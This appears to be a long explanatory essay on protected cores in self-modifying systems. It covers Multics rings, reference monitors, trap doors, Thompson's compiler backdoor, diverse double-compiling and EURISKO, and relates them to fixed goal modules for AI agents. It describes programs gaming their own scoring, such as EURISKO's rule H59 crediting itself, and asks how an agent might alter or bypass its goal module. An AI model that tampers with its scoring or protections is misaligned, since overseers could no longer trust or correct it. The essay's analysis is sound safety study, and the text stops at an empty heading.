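# Lessons from computing history on keeping a protected core inside self-modifying systems

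## What a protected core is and what a fixed goal module would require

A protected core is the part of a computer system that its designers try to stop the rest of the system from changing. One example is the kernel of an operating system, which allocates memory and devices to other programs and which those programs have no permission to rewrite. Another is the start-up code that a manufacturer fixes in a phone's read-only memory. Engineers have built protected cores since the 1960s, mostly to stop users from reading each other's files and to stop one faulty program from crashing the whole machine. People who study advanced AI have since asked whether the same protection could extend to a machine's goals. They want a goal module, a separate component that specifies or scores what an agent should pursue, to stay the same while everything around it improves.

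Self-modification makes this hard. A system modifies itself when it changes its own code, settings, memory or learned parameters (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network). Computers have modified themselves since the earliest designs.

### Instructions and data in one memory

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, an electronic calculator, in the 1940s. Its operators programmed it with cables and switches, which a running program could not move, so no program could change itself. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, about ENIAC's successor, von Neumann (1945) found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ" and to store instructions and numbers together. The motive was economy. Haigh, Priestley and Rope recount in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014) that ENIAC's writable electronic memory held just 200 decimal digits, while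 its cables, switches and tables held roughly 7,000 more. J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, argued that a single large memory would also spare the designer from guessing how much room a problem needed for its program and how much for its data. The earliest use of the name "stored-program computer" that Haigh and colleagues could find dates from 1949, in a small team at IBM.

In such a machine, an instruction is a number at an address, so an instruction that stores numbers can overwrite another instruction. Programs for the 1945 design would have done this constantly. The design had no instructions for conditional branching or for stepping through a table, so a program that had just added the number at address 100 would rewrite its own "add" instruction to point at address 101, then repeat the loop. John Mauchly, Eckert's collaborator, told a Harvard symposium in 1947 that instructions'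 ability to modify other instructions was one of the fundamental characteristics of the new machines.

The same design also limited self-modification. One of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as instruction or data. If a program stored a number over an instruction, the hardware replaced only the address inside it, so the program could change which address an "add" used but could not turn the "add" into a "jump". Haigh and colleagues note that later designs, including the one from von Neumann's own group at Princeton, dropped this rule.

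Ordinary programs soon had less reason to rewrite themselves, because machines acquired proper branch instructions and better ways of computing addresses, and programmers came to see self-modifying code as bad practice. Systems software still modifies code, since loading a program means writing its instructions into memory. The kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system, even edits itself while running. Where it contains an optional feature, it holds a do-nothing instruction, five bytes long on common processors. Android's *static keys*, a copy of the Linux developers' guide to the technique, describes how the kernel overwrites those bytes with a jump when someone switches the feature on. Changing the setting is slow, but checking it afterwards takes almost no time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Static Keys*, the kernel takes locks during the change so that no processor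 is brought online while the code is being patched.

Alan Turing saw a larger use for the same property. In *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), he imagined a machine whose instruction tables could modify themselves when good reason arose. The instructions might eventually be "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still produced the type of result its builders first wanted, much more efficiently. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he predicted that a machine would soon observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better. In both passages the purpose stays fixed while the instructions change, but Turing did not explain what would keep it fixed. He did argue in the lecture that the machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards. The machine would then learn those standards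 and store them in the part of memory that changes.

Von Neumann separated the instructions for a particular problem from the control circuits, which carry out whatever instructions they are given. No program can rewrite those circuits, and they do not limit what a program is for. A component can therefore be unalterable and have no bearing on the system's purpose.

### A program that rewrites its own rules

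Take a small program that sorts a person's mail into folders. Its memory has four parts.

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Rules | "Invoices" sends messages containing the word "invoice" to Accounts. "Strangers" sends messages from unknown senders to Junk. Each rule carries a confidence between 0 and 1. |
| Scores | One number for each rule. |
| Scoring routine | Instructions that compute each score: the messages the user left where the rule put them, minus the messages the user moved elsewhere. |
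| Permission table | A list of the parts that the program may write to. |

Over a month, the user leaves 40 of the messages that the "Invoices" rule filed where they are and moves 2, which gives the rule a score of 38. For "Strangers", the user leaves 30 and moves 25, which gives a score of 5. When both rules match a message, the program multiplies each rule's score by its confidence and follows the rule with the larger product. Occasionally, the program tries a small change to something it is allowed to write to, and keeps the change if the total of the scores, now 43, goes up.

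Suppose first that the program may write only to the rules, as the programmer intended. This often works. For example, a narrower version of "Strangers" catches fewer messages from real people, so the user moves fewer of them back and the score rises. But a rule that files mail in a folder the user never opens will score even higher, because the user won't move messages they haven't seen. The scoring routine still counts as the programmer wrote it, but the count is a poor measure of usefulness.

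The confidences are another weakness, because they are stored among the rules. If an error cuts the confidence of "Invoices" from 1 to 0.1, its product falls to 3.8, below the 5 of "Strangers". "Strangers" then takes precedence for every message that both rules match, so bills from new suppliers go to Junk. This happens even though both scores are still accurate and the routine that computed them is unchanged.

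The scoring routine has to store its results somewhere, so the memory that holds the scores cannot be read-only for all code. If the step that tries out changes can also write there, the quickest way to raise the total is to enter a higher number. Entering 9,999 beside "Strangers" raises the total from 43 to 10,037. The scoring routine is unchanged, but the program is now guided by numbers the routine did not produce.

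If the scoring routine is writable, the program can alter a single instruction in it, changing the minus sign to a plus. "Invoices" then scores 42 and "Strangers" scores 55. The total rises to 97, so the program keeps the change. From then on, a rule scores higher the more mail it files, whether or not it files the mail correctly. The alteration also lasts, because restoring the minus sign would lower the total from 97 to 43, and the program discards any change that lowers the total.

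In the last case, the program can write to the permission table. Marking the scoring routine read-only no longer protects it, because the program can remove the mark with one write and change the routine with the next. All the other restrictions depended on this table too. A row declaring the table itself read-only helps only if something outside the program's reach checks every attempted write against the table. Engineers later called this mechanism a reference monitor, and without it nothing enforces the table.

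A programmer might respond by permanently locking the table and the routine, but this would also make the flaw that favours unopened folders permanent. Keeping a way to repair the routine avoids this, but also leaves the routine open to other changes.

### Four questions about any core

The example gives four questions to put to any protected core:

1. Can the core be altered? The scoring routine was safe only for as long as the permission table was.
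2. Can it be bypassed? A number written straight into the scores never went through the routine.
3. Is it correct? An accurate count still favoured a folder that nobody opened.
4. Does it still determine what the system does? With a confidence of 0.1, the rule with the higher score lost to the rule with the lower one.

A design can answer one of these questions well and the next badly. Bypassing happens when a value or an action gets around the core, but the core can also lose control of the outcome even when everything passes through it. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) collects several real frauds against everyday machines that show this difference.

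Satellite broadcasters cut off customers who stopped paying by sending the decoder an over-the-air command to disable the customer's smartcard. Attackers bypassed this by replacing a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the command, so it never reached the unaltered card. A large British bank had a problem of correctness. Its cash machines, when working offline, checked a customer's PIN against an encrypted copy on the card, but nothing tied that copy to the account number. The check worked as designed, but it established only that the customer knew the PIN on the card, not that the PIN belonged to the account.

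The closest parallel to the mail program's confidence figure is the prepaid electricity meter. Customers bought a token in a shop and took it home to the meter. One system protected the value on the token from tampering, but not the tariff code, which set the price of each unit. The meter divided the value by the tariff, so ten dollars would buy 100 units at ten cents each, or 10,000 units at a tenth of a cent. Anderson and Needham report that tokens with a tiny tariff kept a meter running almost for ever, even though the value on them was protected.

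Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters, which found that the great majority of security failures came from blunders in design and management that somebody happened to exploit. Direct attacks on the encryption were rare. The surveys are a narrow sample, covering two industries in the early 1990s, but they are a reason not to put all the effort into the first question, which the phrase "a goal module it cannot alter" emphasizes.

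### Accident, attack and search

A core can fail under three different pressures. The first designers worried most about accidental damage. Von Neumann observed that any device has some probability of malfunction, that this probability may not stay negligible over a long calculation, and that a single error can spoil the entire output. He suggested that the machine might detect its most common faults, signal their location and stop. A stray electrical pulse is no more likely to hit the permission table than any other spot of the same size, so engineers can estimate how often it will happen and add enough checks and copies to make disaster rare. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls this programming Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will.

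An outside attacker chooses where to attack. Anderson and Needham compared defending against one to programming a computer under Satan's control, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Estimates of how often a fault occurs by chance are of little use here, because the attacker looks for the rare case and then repeats it. Even small programs can hide serious flaws for years. The programs they discussed were protocols in which two parties exchange two to five messages to establish who they are. A serious flaw in one of them went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, in a protocol Needham had helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen.

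The mail program tried changes and kept the ones that raised the total, which included entering 9,999. This happened without a fault or an enemy. Any process that generates many variations and keeps the best-scoring ones will tend to find a loophole in the scoring if one is within reach, even if no one intended it to. Something close to this happened in EURISKO, a program of the late 1970s and early 1980s that rewrote its own rules.

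A search of this kind finds weak points much as an attacker does, but it starts inside the system, with whatever permissions the system already has. Defences against accidents may not stop it. For example, a checksum is a number computed from the contents of memory so that any change shows up. It will catch damage from a stray pulse, but not a program that rewrites the contents and updates the checksum to match. The risk also grows as the system gets better, because a process that is better at finding real improvements is usually better at finding false ones.

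### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Some agents can already edit the instructions, notes and code that shape their later behaviour. Suppose a builder put such an agent's goals in a separate module and gave the agent no permission to change it. Could the agent still alter the module indirectly, perhaps through the other machines or people that maintain it? Would every action depend on the module, or only the actions the builder had thought of? Would the module reflect what the builder meant in situations nobody had foreseen? Would it still guide the agent after the rest of the agent had rewritten itself? A module that scores outcomes can rank an action only by using a prediction of what the action will lead to. That prediction,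 like the confidence figure in the mail program, comes from the part of the agent that changes.

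## 1965 to 1985: privilege rings and the trusted computing base

A permission table protects nothing unless something beyond the program's reach enforces it. The designers of Multics, a computer system that many people could use at once, had the processor enforce permissions. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began planning Multics in 1965 and developed it with Honeywell, a computer manufacturer, and, until 1969, with Bell Telephone Laboratories. They envisioned a "computer utility" that would serve many customers from one large machine. These customers would want to share programs and data, but some might be rivals who needed to keep each other out of their files.

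Sharing is harder to arrange than separation. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes a user A who wants to let user B consult a sensitive file, but only through a program of A's that audits each use. B's session should have access to the file only while A's program is running. A list of the files each user may open cannot express this rule, because B is the user throughout, so access rights have to depend on which code is running.

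### Eight rings

Many computers of the 1960s had two levels of privilege, one for the supervisor (the core of the operating system) and one for users' programs. Multics had eight privilege rings, numbered 0 to 7, and its supervisor ran in ring 0. Code in any ring could read and write at least as much as code in higher-numbered rings. A process, meaning one user's running session, moved between rings as it passed from one program to another.

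Multics divided memory into segments, each typically holding one program or one body of data. The supervisor kept a descriptor for every segment that a process could use, containing the segment's location in memory, the user's permissions to read, write and execute it, and three ring numbers. The permissions and ring numbers came from the segment's access control list, which named the people who could use it. Instructions referred to a segment only by its number, so the processor had to look up its location in the descriptor every time. In the same step, it compared the process's current ring with the ring numbers in the descriptor. A program could not skip this check, because it could not reach the segment without the descriptor.

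On the first Multics processor, the Honeywell 645, the supervisor had to handle every call that crossed from one ring to another. Schroeder and Saltzer describe the design for its replacement, the Honeywell 6180, which did nearly all of this work in hardware.

### A routine with the numbers 1, 3 and 5

A segment's three ring numbers set the limits of four ranges of rings, most of which Schroeder and Saltzer called brackets. Code running in ring 0 through the first number may write to the segment, and code in ring 0 through the second may read it. Code in the rings from the first number through the second may execute the segment directly. Code in higher rings, up to the third number, may execute it only by entering at a gate, a fixed entry point.

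Suppose a segment holds a routine that updates a shared ledger. The segment's numbers are 1, 3 and 5, and the user has permission to read, write and execute it.

| Ring of the calling code | Write to the routine | Read the routine | Run the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Only after the supervisor moves the process out to ring 1 |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in ring 1 |
| 2 or 3 | No | Yes | Yes, in the caller's own ring |
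| 4 or 5 | No | No | Only through a gate, and then in ring 3 |
| 6 or 7 | No | No | No |

A process that calls from ring 5 therefore moves to ring 3, the least privileged ring in which the routine can run. While the routine runs, the process can reach everything accessible from ring 3, but the routine's instructions control how it uses that access. When the routine finishes, the process returns to ring 5. The processor records which ring the call came from, so the caller cannot arrange to return to a more privileged one.

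Gates matter because a routine usually begins by checking the request. If outside code could jump into the middle of the routine, it would skip the checks and still get ring 3 privileges. In Multics, the gates were together at the start of the segment, and the descriptor recorded how many there were. The processor blocked calls from rings 4 and 5 to any other point.

Ring 1 is the only ring whose code can both rewrite this routine and run it in place. Schroeder and Saltzer arranged this by using the same number for the top of the write bracket and the bottom of the execute bracket. They saw this as an advantage because it prevented anyone from mistakenly letting several rings do both. Code could still modify itself in one ring, unless its write permission was switched off.

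### Requests from less privileged code

A gate fixes where a call enters but does not limit what the caller can ask for. Suppose a program in ring 5 calls the ledger routine and gives it an address at which to write the result. The address belongs to a file that code in ring 3 may change but code in ring 5 may not. The routine runs in ring 3, so a check of the current ring alone would allow the write. The caller would then have used the routine's privilege to change a file it could not change itself, without altering or bypassing the routine.

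To prevent this, Schroeder and Saltzer attached a ring number to every address. As the processor computed an address, it set this number to the highest of several values: the ring in which the process was running, the ring number stored with each pointer it followed, and the highest ring that could have written to any segment holding one of those pointers. The segments mattered because any code that could write to them might have planted a false pointer. In the ledger example, the highest number is 5, so the processor treats the write as coming from ring 5 and blocks it. The check depends on who could have influenced the request as well as which code carries it out. Developers of language models have since tried something similar by training models to give some sources of instructions priority over others.

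Rings protect code only from less privileged code. Code in ring 3 is safe from code in ring 5 but not from code in ring 1. Code in ring 0 can alter anything else there, so a goal module in ring 0 would be safe from the outer rings but exposed to the rest of the supervisor. Schroeder and Saltzer knew of more general schemes in which any program could protect itself from any other, but they thought making one simple and economical was a difficult research problem. They valued simplicity partly for safety, because people must understand a mechanism completely to be confident that nobody can get around it.

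### Three requirements for a reference monitor

A 1965 Multics design paper disclaimed protection against "sustained and intelligently conceived espionage", according to *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history of Multics security by Van Vleck, one of the system's developers. The US Air Force needed such protection because it wanted its Pentagon data centre to serve people with different security clearances from one machine. Major Roger Schell, who had earned a doctorate at MIT for work on Multics, convened a panel to study the problem. The panel's 1972 report, which bears the name of the consultant James P. Anderson, introduced the idea of the reference monitor.

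Schell and a younger officer, Paul Karger, then spent part of their time trying to break into Multics, and reported the results in 1974. Karger and Schell, in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), reprint their report with a commentary. It restates the panel's three requirements for a reference monitor:

1. It must be tamperproof.
2. The system must invoke it for every reference to data.
3. It must be small enough for people to prove it correct.

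These match three of the four questions about any core, but leave out whether the core still determines what the system does. The Air Force didn't need that one, because a reference monitor only has to control which files a program can open, and the programmer decides what the program does with them. A goal module would also have to influence what the program does with the files.

The size requirement follows from the limits of testing. Karger and Schell pointed out that a team of experts can show that a system has flaws but can never show that none remain. Only a proof could do that, and commercial systems of the time were far too large and complex for anyone to attempt one. Their designers also tried and failed to make them resistant to tampering, and usually left bypasses for special maintenance programs.

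### The Air Force evaluation

The evaluation began after the Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics and Honeywell declined because it considered the system secure enough. Karger and Schell set out to find evidence to the contrary, using less than half of one person's working time. They aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They practised on a Multics machine at an Air Force research centre in Rome, New York, before trying anything at MIT, where they used no privileged accounts.

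To see whether a failing hardware component would ever let a forbidden operation through, they wrote a program that attempted one security-sensitive operation each minute. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year and detected no such failure, but it did reveal a design error that let a rare combination of instructions bypass the check on reading and writing. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification to MIT's machine, which engineers then made at every other site. This routine maintenance change had broken one of the most fundamental rules of Multics, that the hardware checks every reference to a segment. The absence of component failures was no evidence against such an error, because a design error can occur even when every component works.

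One weakness in the software was that the supervisor did not adequately check its callers' arguments. This was the ledger problem again, on the older processor, where software had to do the checking. MIT researchers who audited the supervisor in 1973 found a related mistake. In some places it checked a value and used it later, so someone could change it in between. According to Van Vleck, they found at least eight exploitable cases and fixed them by having the supervisor copy its arguments before using them.

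The move to the new processor introduced another flaw. The old version of Multics had a separate set of descriptors for each ring, and the new version merged the sets. One highly privileged gate had two descriptors, which was harmless while they were in separate sets. After the merger, one gave ordinary users the access that the other denied. Karger and Schell found and exploited the flaw in less than five hours of work. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by displaying an unauthorized message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March.

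Access to ring 0's data also let them defeat the operating procedures. They changed the record of who was logged in, which the rest of the system treated as impossible to forge. They also reset the dates that staff checked for signs of tampering. The audit records were stored on the machine being audited, so anyone who controlled the machine could alter them.

Karger and Schell estimated that the whole effort took 257 hours of work and $1,560 in computer charges. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience as a Multics programmer could have done the same. Both men had worked on Multics at MIT, which must have helped, although any user there could read the source code. Their results show that a careful design with rings, gates and checks on every reference could still fail in all three areas. The search was neither exhaustive nor systematic, so it cannot be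 used to estimate how many flaws Multics had.

They still rated Multics as significantly better than other systems of the time, and thought that, with improvements, it could serve a group of users who all had at least a Secret clearance. They wanted Honeywell to rebuild it around a small security kernel before it was used by people who might be hostile.

### A trap door in the routine that set the brackets

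An attacker who relies on a flaw loses access when the manufacturer repairs it, but a trap door, a concealed change that lets an attacker in later, can last much longer. Karger and Schell planted trap doors in Multics to find out whether quality checks would catch them and whether Honeywell would deliver them to customers.

They put one trap door in the supervisor for the older processor. It responded only to a secret 72-bit key, so anyone was unlikely to trigger it by accident or in testing. Honeywell removed it by recompiling the routine after a briefing in the spring of 1973. They put a second trap door in the new processor's software, on the development machine at MIT. It was in the routine that officially changes a segment's ring brackets, the numbers that the hardware checks. They kept this trap door harmless, and nobody could have misused it without first changing one instruction.

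Honeywell shipped the altered routine to the Air Force's machine in the Pentagon, where Karger and Schell confirmed that it had arrived. Their 1974 report hinted at it briefly, but nobody discovered it until about a year later, when an odd error code revealed it during an intensive security audit at General Motors, another Multics customer.

Accounts of this episode conflict. A page on Multicians, the history site Van Vleck runs, states that nobody ever discovered a back door in Multics on the new processor. Karger and Schell's account is more convincing because they planted the change themselves, and they cite another page on the same site that describes its discovery.

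The rings could not have prevented this, because the change did not come through a gate. Multics loaded ring 0 from a tape each time it started, and staff made new tapes from copies of the software stored online. Ordinary access control lists protected those copies. Someone who could alter them could change ring 0 without attacking it while it ran, because the next tape would install the alteration with full privileges. Similarly, if people can repair or replace a goal module, the process for installing those changes needs as much protection as the module.

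### The trusted computing base

Ring 0 was also too big. In 1973 it occupied about 628K bytes of code and read-only data, which people then considered very large. By Van Vleck's count, it had about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, and trusted programs outside it added another 10,000. Some of the code in ring 0 had nothing to do with security. The designers had put the code that links programs together there for efficiency. This gave it the same power as the code that enforced the security rules, so anyone who wanted to verify that the rules were enforced had to examine it too.

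Honeywell, MIT and the Air Force began a project to move such code out. The prototypes seemed likely to halve the size of ring 0, but with a noticeable loss of speed. The Air Force ordered an end to its computer security work in August 1976, and the Multics developers never had the resources to solve the speed problem, so the smaller version did not reach customers. Later systems grew larger instead. Karger and Schell cite an estimate of 1,767K bytes for one security module and its example policy in a 2002 version of Linux, not counting the rest of the kernel. They warn that these figures are inexact.

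The US Department of Defense (1985) turned the panel's ideas into a standard, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known in the field as the Orange Book. The standard calls the part of a system that must be protected the trusted computing base, or TCB. The TCB consists of all the protection mechanisms that together enforce the system's security policy, whether in hardware, firmware (the software built into devices) or ordinary software. Correct enforcement depends only on these mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings, such as each user's clearance.

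The idea of a trusted computing base is useful because it includes everything a policy depends on, even parts the designers did not choose to protect. In the mail program, a policy that the higher-scoring rule should win depends on the confidence figures, so they would belong to the trusted computing base even though the program could rewrite them. A goal module's trusted computing base would likewise include the predictions behind its rankings, so locking only the module would leave part of that base open to change.

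The Orange Book had seven levels, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Multics earned B2 in 1985. To reach B3, its developers would have had to move the unrelated code out of ring 0, among other changes. A1 also called for formal methods of design and verification. A few systems reached A1, including GEMSOS, a security kernel for ordinary Intel processors. Much later, the developers of a small kernel, seL4, went further and proved properties of its actual code. Steve Lipner, who had managed some of the early research, later judged the Orange Book a failure if its aim was to produce many highly secure systems. He thought it had done better at persuading manufacturers to include security controls at all.

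A1 also required developers to generate new versions of a system from source code, using a compiler they kept under strict control. This requirement came directly from the Multics evaluation.

### A change with no trace in the source

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable, which a processor runs. Karger and Schell had made their changes in executables, where nobody reading the source would see them. A customer could remove such a change by compiling the source again, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code so that the Pentagon could do this. But the 1974 report warned that someone could put a trap door in the compiler, which could then insert hidden code whenever it compiled part of the supervisor. The Multics compiler was written in PL/I, the language it translated, so it could also insert the trap door into each new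 version of itself.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, read this warning and built such a compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains the principle with a harmless example from C, in which programmers write certain special characters as a backslash and a letter. Suppose they want the compiler to accept a new one, "\v", for the character with code number 11. The existing compiler does not recognize "\v", so they first write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile that. The resulting executable can translate "\v", so they can now replace the 11 in the source with "\v", and the executable will fill in the number when it compiles the next version. Each later compiler gets the number from the one before, although the number no longer appears in the source.

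Thompson used the same effect to hide a change in a compiler. When the altered compiler compiled the Unix login command, it added a password that would let him in as any user. When it compiled the compiler itself, it added both alterations to the new copy. He could then restore the original source code, and every compiler built from it would still carry the change. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Someone could hide the same kind of change in other tools that handle programs, or in the processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

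Thompson tried the attack on colleagues, but the compiler was never released externally. Because of a mistake he made, the compiler grew by one byte each time someone recompiled it. His colleagues noticed the growth and experimented until the malicious code stopped reproducing, perhaps without realizing what it was. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives this account and adds that it would be unwise to expect future attackers to make the same mistake.

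A compiler that compiles itself is a slow kind of self-modifying system, in which each version builds the next. Thompson showed that such a system can rebuild itself many times from clean source code and still keep a behaviour that the code does not contain. Checking the text of a goal module would likewise not be enough if the tools that build and load it could change it.

### Checking a compiler with a different one

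David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect such changes in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). The basic idea came from a short message that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose the suspect compiler is A, and its makers say that they produced it by compiling A's source with an older compiler, P. The test also needs a separate compiler, T, and has three steps:

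1. Compile P's source with T. Call the result P2.
2. Compile A's source with P2. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

If A2 and A are identical, then A's source accurately represents A, as long as the test's assumptions hold.

P and P2 will usually differ, because two different compilers almost never produce identical executables. But they are translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler compares them to two versions of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Different compilers will translate the program into different instructions, but both versions should print 4. A compiler's output is another program, so P and P2 should produce identical executables when they compile A's source. If P had inserted a hidden change into A, A2 would lack it unless T had inserted the same one.

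The test depends on several assumptions:

- The people running it must have good reason to believe that T, the machines they use, the comparison program and their means of obtaining the files contain nothing that would affect the result. T may be slow, faulty or even malicious in other ways.
- T must interpret P's source correctly, including any non-standard features of the language.
- The compiler that P's source describes must be deterministic, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input.

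Wheeler proved that the method works under a precise version of these assumptions, and tried it on four compilers. These included GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and a small Lisp compiler that he had corrupted on purpose. The test detected the corruption. Before running the test, he recommends checking that A's makers can reproduce A by their own process. In his experience they often cannot, because they have not recorded everything that affected the original build.

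The method still requires trust, but an attacker now has to corrupt both A and whichever compiler the defender picks as T. The defender can pick T after the attack, or write it specially. How much this helps depends on how different the tools are. When developers applied the test to GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source, they used three versions of Linux and got identical results each time. But all three builds used some version of GCC and shared other components, so Wheeler considers the added confidence limited.

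A pass also doesn't show that the source is good, so someone still has to read it and decide whether the compiler does what it should. For hardware, even the comparison is difficult, because there is no easy way to confirm that two chips are identical.

The assumption about determinism may be the hardest to meet for a system that repeatedly rebuilds itself. Wheeler's test works because a compiler's source specifies exactly what its output should be. The test could check that a system has copied a goal module faithfully, but not a change meant to make the system behave differently.

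### From eight rings to two, and the layers beneath

Multics's designers originally planned 64 rings and cut the number to eight in 1971. Most processors in later use have fewer, and their operating systems use fewer still. Intel's 80286 processor, from 1982, had four rings, with segments, descriptors and gates much like those of Multics. Its successor, the 80386, could also divide memory into small fixed-size pages, but page protection distinguished only between user code and supervisor code, and rings 0, 1 and 2 all counted as supervisor. Many other makes of processor had only two modes, so developers who wanted their operating systems to run on those too had little reason to use the extra rings. Windows and Linux settled on ring 0 for the kernel and ring 3 for everything else. Karger and Schell noted in 2002 that hardly any system used the protective features of Intel's segments, apart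 from a few designed for security, such as GEMSOS.

With two rings, every part of the kernel has full control over every other part. A printer or graphics card driver often runs in ring 0, so a bug in it can damage the code that checks permissions. Multics had the same problem with its linking code, on a much smaller scale.

Processor makers later added privileged layers beneath the operating system. In 1990 Intel introduced system management mode, which lets a computer's firmware interrupt the operating system to handle tasks such as power management, using memory that the operating system cannot read. From 2005, Intel and AMD added support for hypervisors, programs that run several operating systems on one machine. Each operating system's kernel still runs in ring 0, but the hypervisor controls which memory and devices the kernel can reach. Many Intel computers also contain a separate small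 processor with its own software, which can keep working while the main processor is off. Engineers informally give these layers negative ring numbers.

A layer beneath the kernel can protect it from code running with the kernel's own privileges. Since 2015, for example, Windows has been able to use a hypervisor to prevent ring 0 code from altering part of its code-checking machinery. But the hypervisor and the firmware that starts it then become part of the trusted computing base, and a flaw in either can undo protections that the kernel enforces correctly.

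## 1976 to 1991: programs and languages that can rewrite themselves

The Multics rings stopped users' programs from changing the code that controlled them. Some artificial intelligence researchers of the same period wanted a program to change the code that controlled it, so that it could improve its own methods. Many of them worked in Lisp, which suited this aim because Lisp programs are lists and also store their data in lists. One Lisp program can therefore take another apart, rearrange the pieces and run the result.

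In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then finishing a doctorate at Stanford University, began work on EURISKO, a program of this kind. His previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics by following several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they did not suit the numbers AM was now studying. He wanted EURISKO to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

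### Rules stored as data

EURISKO stored its knowledge in units, records with named slots. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of an energy gun, a weapon in a war game. Its unit had slots for the categories the gun belonged to, the unit's creator, and the gun's worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The worth started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships with enough armour were immune to energy guns.

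Each heuristic rule was a unit too, with slots for its conditions, actions, worth and past performance. Other things being equal, EURISKO chose rules with higher worth. Rules could also work on other rules. For example, a rule called H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered another rule for making it more general. EURISKO replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never actually relevant, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried each some of the time, and eventually kept two.

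The control loop, which determined what the program did next, was also a set of units. It chose a topic, then a task within that topic, then a rule to run, and reviewed the results. Russell Greiner, who worked on the project, explains in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981) that a user could make the program run the least interesting task just by flipping one "less than" sign in the unit that picked the most interesting one.

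Even EURISKO's responses to people depended on rules it could edit. When a user asked for a change, EURISKO added the request to its task list with a very high priority, but another task could still come first. It dealt with interruptions quickly, but Lenat wrote that this was "only due to courtesy (as defined by rules)". A change to those rules could have made it respond more slowly.

### Changes to its own code

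Lenat made the control loop editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. In a draft from March 1981, Greiner wrote that users were making almost all the significant changes, but he expected EURISKO to make such changes itself before long.

EURISKO did better with small pieces of code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, which checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, which checks whether two objects have the same contents. EURISKO found that the tests were related and went through its own code replacing one with the other. Most of the replacements were useless or caused bugs, but a few were improvements. The experiments also exposed a fault that made EQUAL needlessly slow in that version of Lisp.

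Some of EURISKO's changes damaged the Lisp environment it was running in as well as its own code. After it formed the concept of atoms, Lisp's basic symbols, it began overwriting data attached to them, which destroyed the environment. Lenat found this hard to prevent once the program was capable of it.

Lenat came to think that large programs break easily because thousands of pieces depend on one another, so a random change is much more likely to cause an error than an improvement. EURISKO's changes worked mainly where he had divided the code into short slots, each with a known purpose. Over the years, the average piece of code in a heuristic's slot shrank from 60 lines to three. The control loop remained much as Lenat had written it because EURISKO was bad at rewriting it. That would not protect the loop from a program that was better at rewriting code.

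### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good, so he monitored it closely. He found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so EURISKO gave it credit for other rules' work. In a slightly different account by Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, the rule looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and put its name in the slot for their creator.

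H59 falsified the records used to calculate worth, instead of changing a worth directly as the mail program did when it entered 9,999 as a score. Locking the code that calculated worth would not have stopped H59, because it did not need to change that code. Multics avoided a similar problem by having the processor, not the caller, record where each call came from.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he put there. He does not describe a rule disabling a safeguard, but nothing would have stopped one from doing so. EURISKO had been designed so that it could change everything about itself, but Lenat finally added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

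Lenat's paper has only one sentence about this core. He does not say what it contained, how the system protected it, or whether any later rule got around the protection. If the core contained only the code that awarded credit, rules could still have falsified the list of discoverers. If it ran in the same Lisp environment as everything else, it could also have suffered the kind of damage that EURISKO did through atoms. The paper is evidence that an unprotected scoring system failed, but it does not show that the protected one worked.

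Another strange rule came from what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". The rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should delete them. It was itself machine-made, and happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a set of project notes, had already suggested that a rule for destroying troublesome units might eventually destroy itself.

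Lenat was lucky with the order in which EURISKO deleted its heuristics. If it had started with others, it could have lost much of what it had learned before it reached the one causing the deletions. Protecting the scoring code would not necessarily have helped, because EURISKO was supposed to be able to delete bad heuristics.

### The recovered source code

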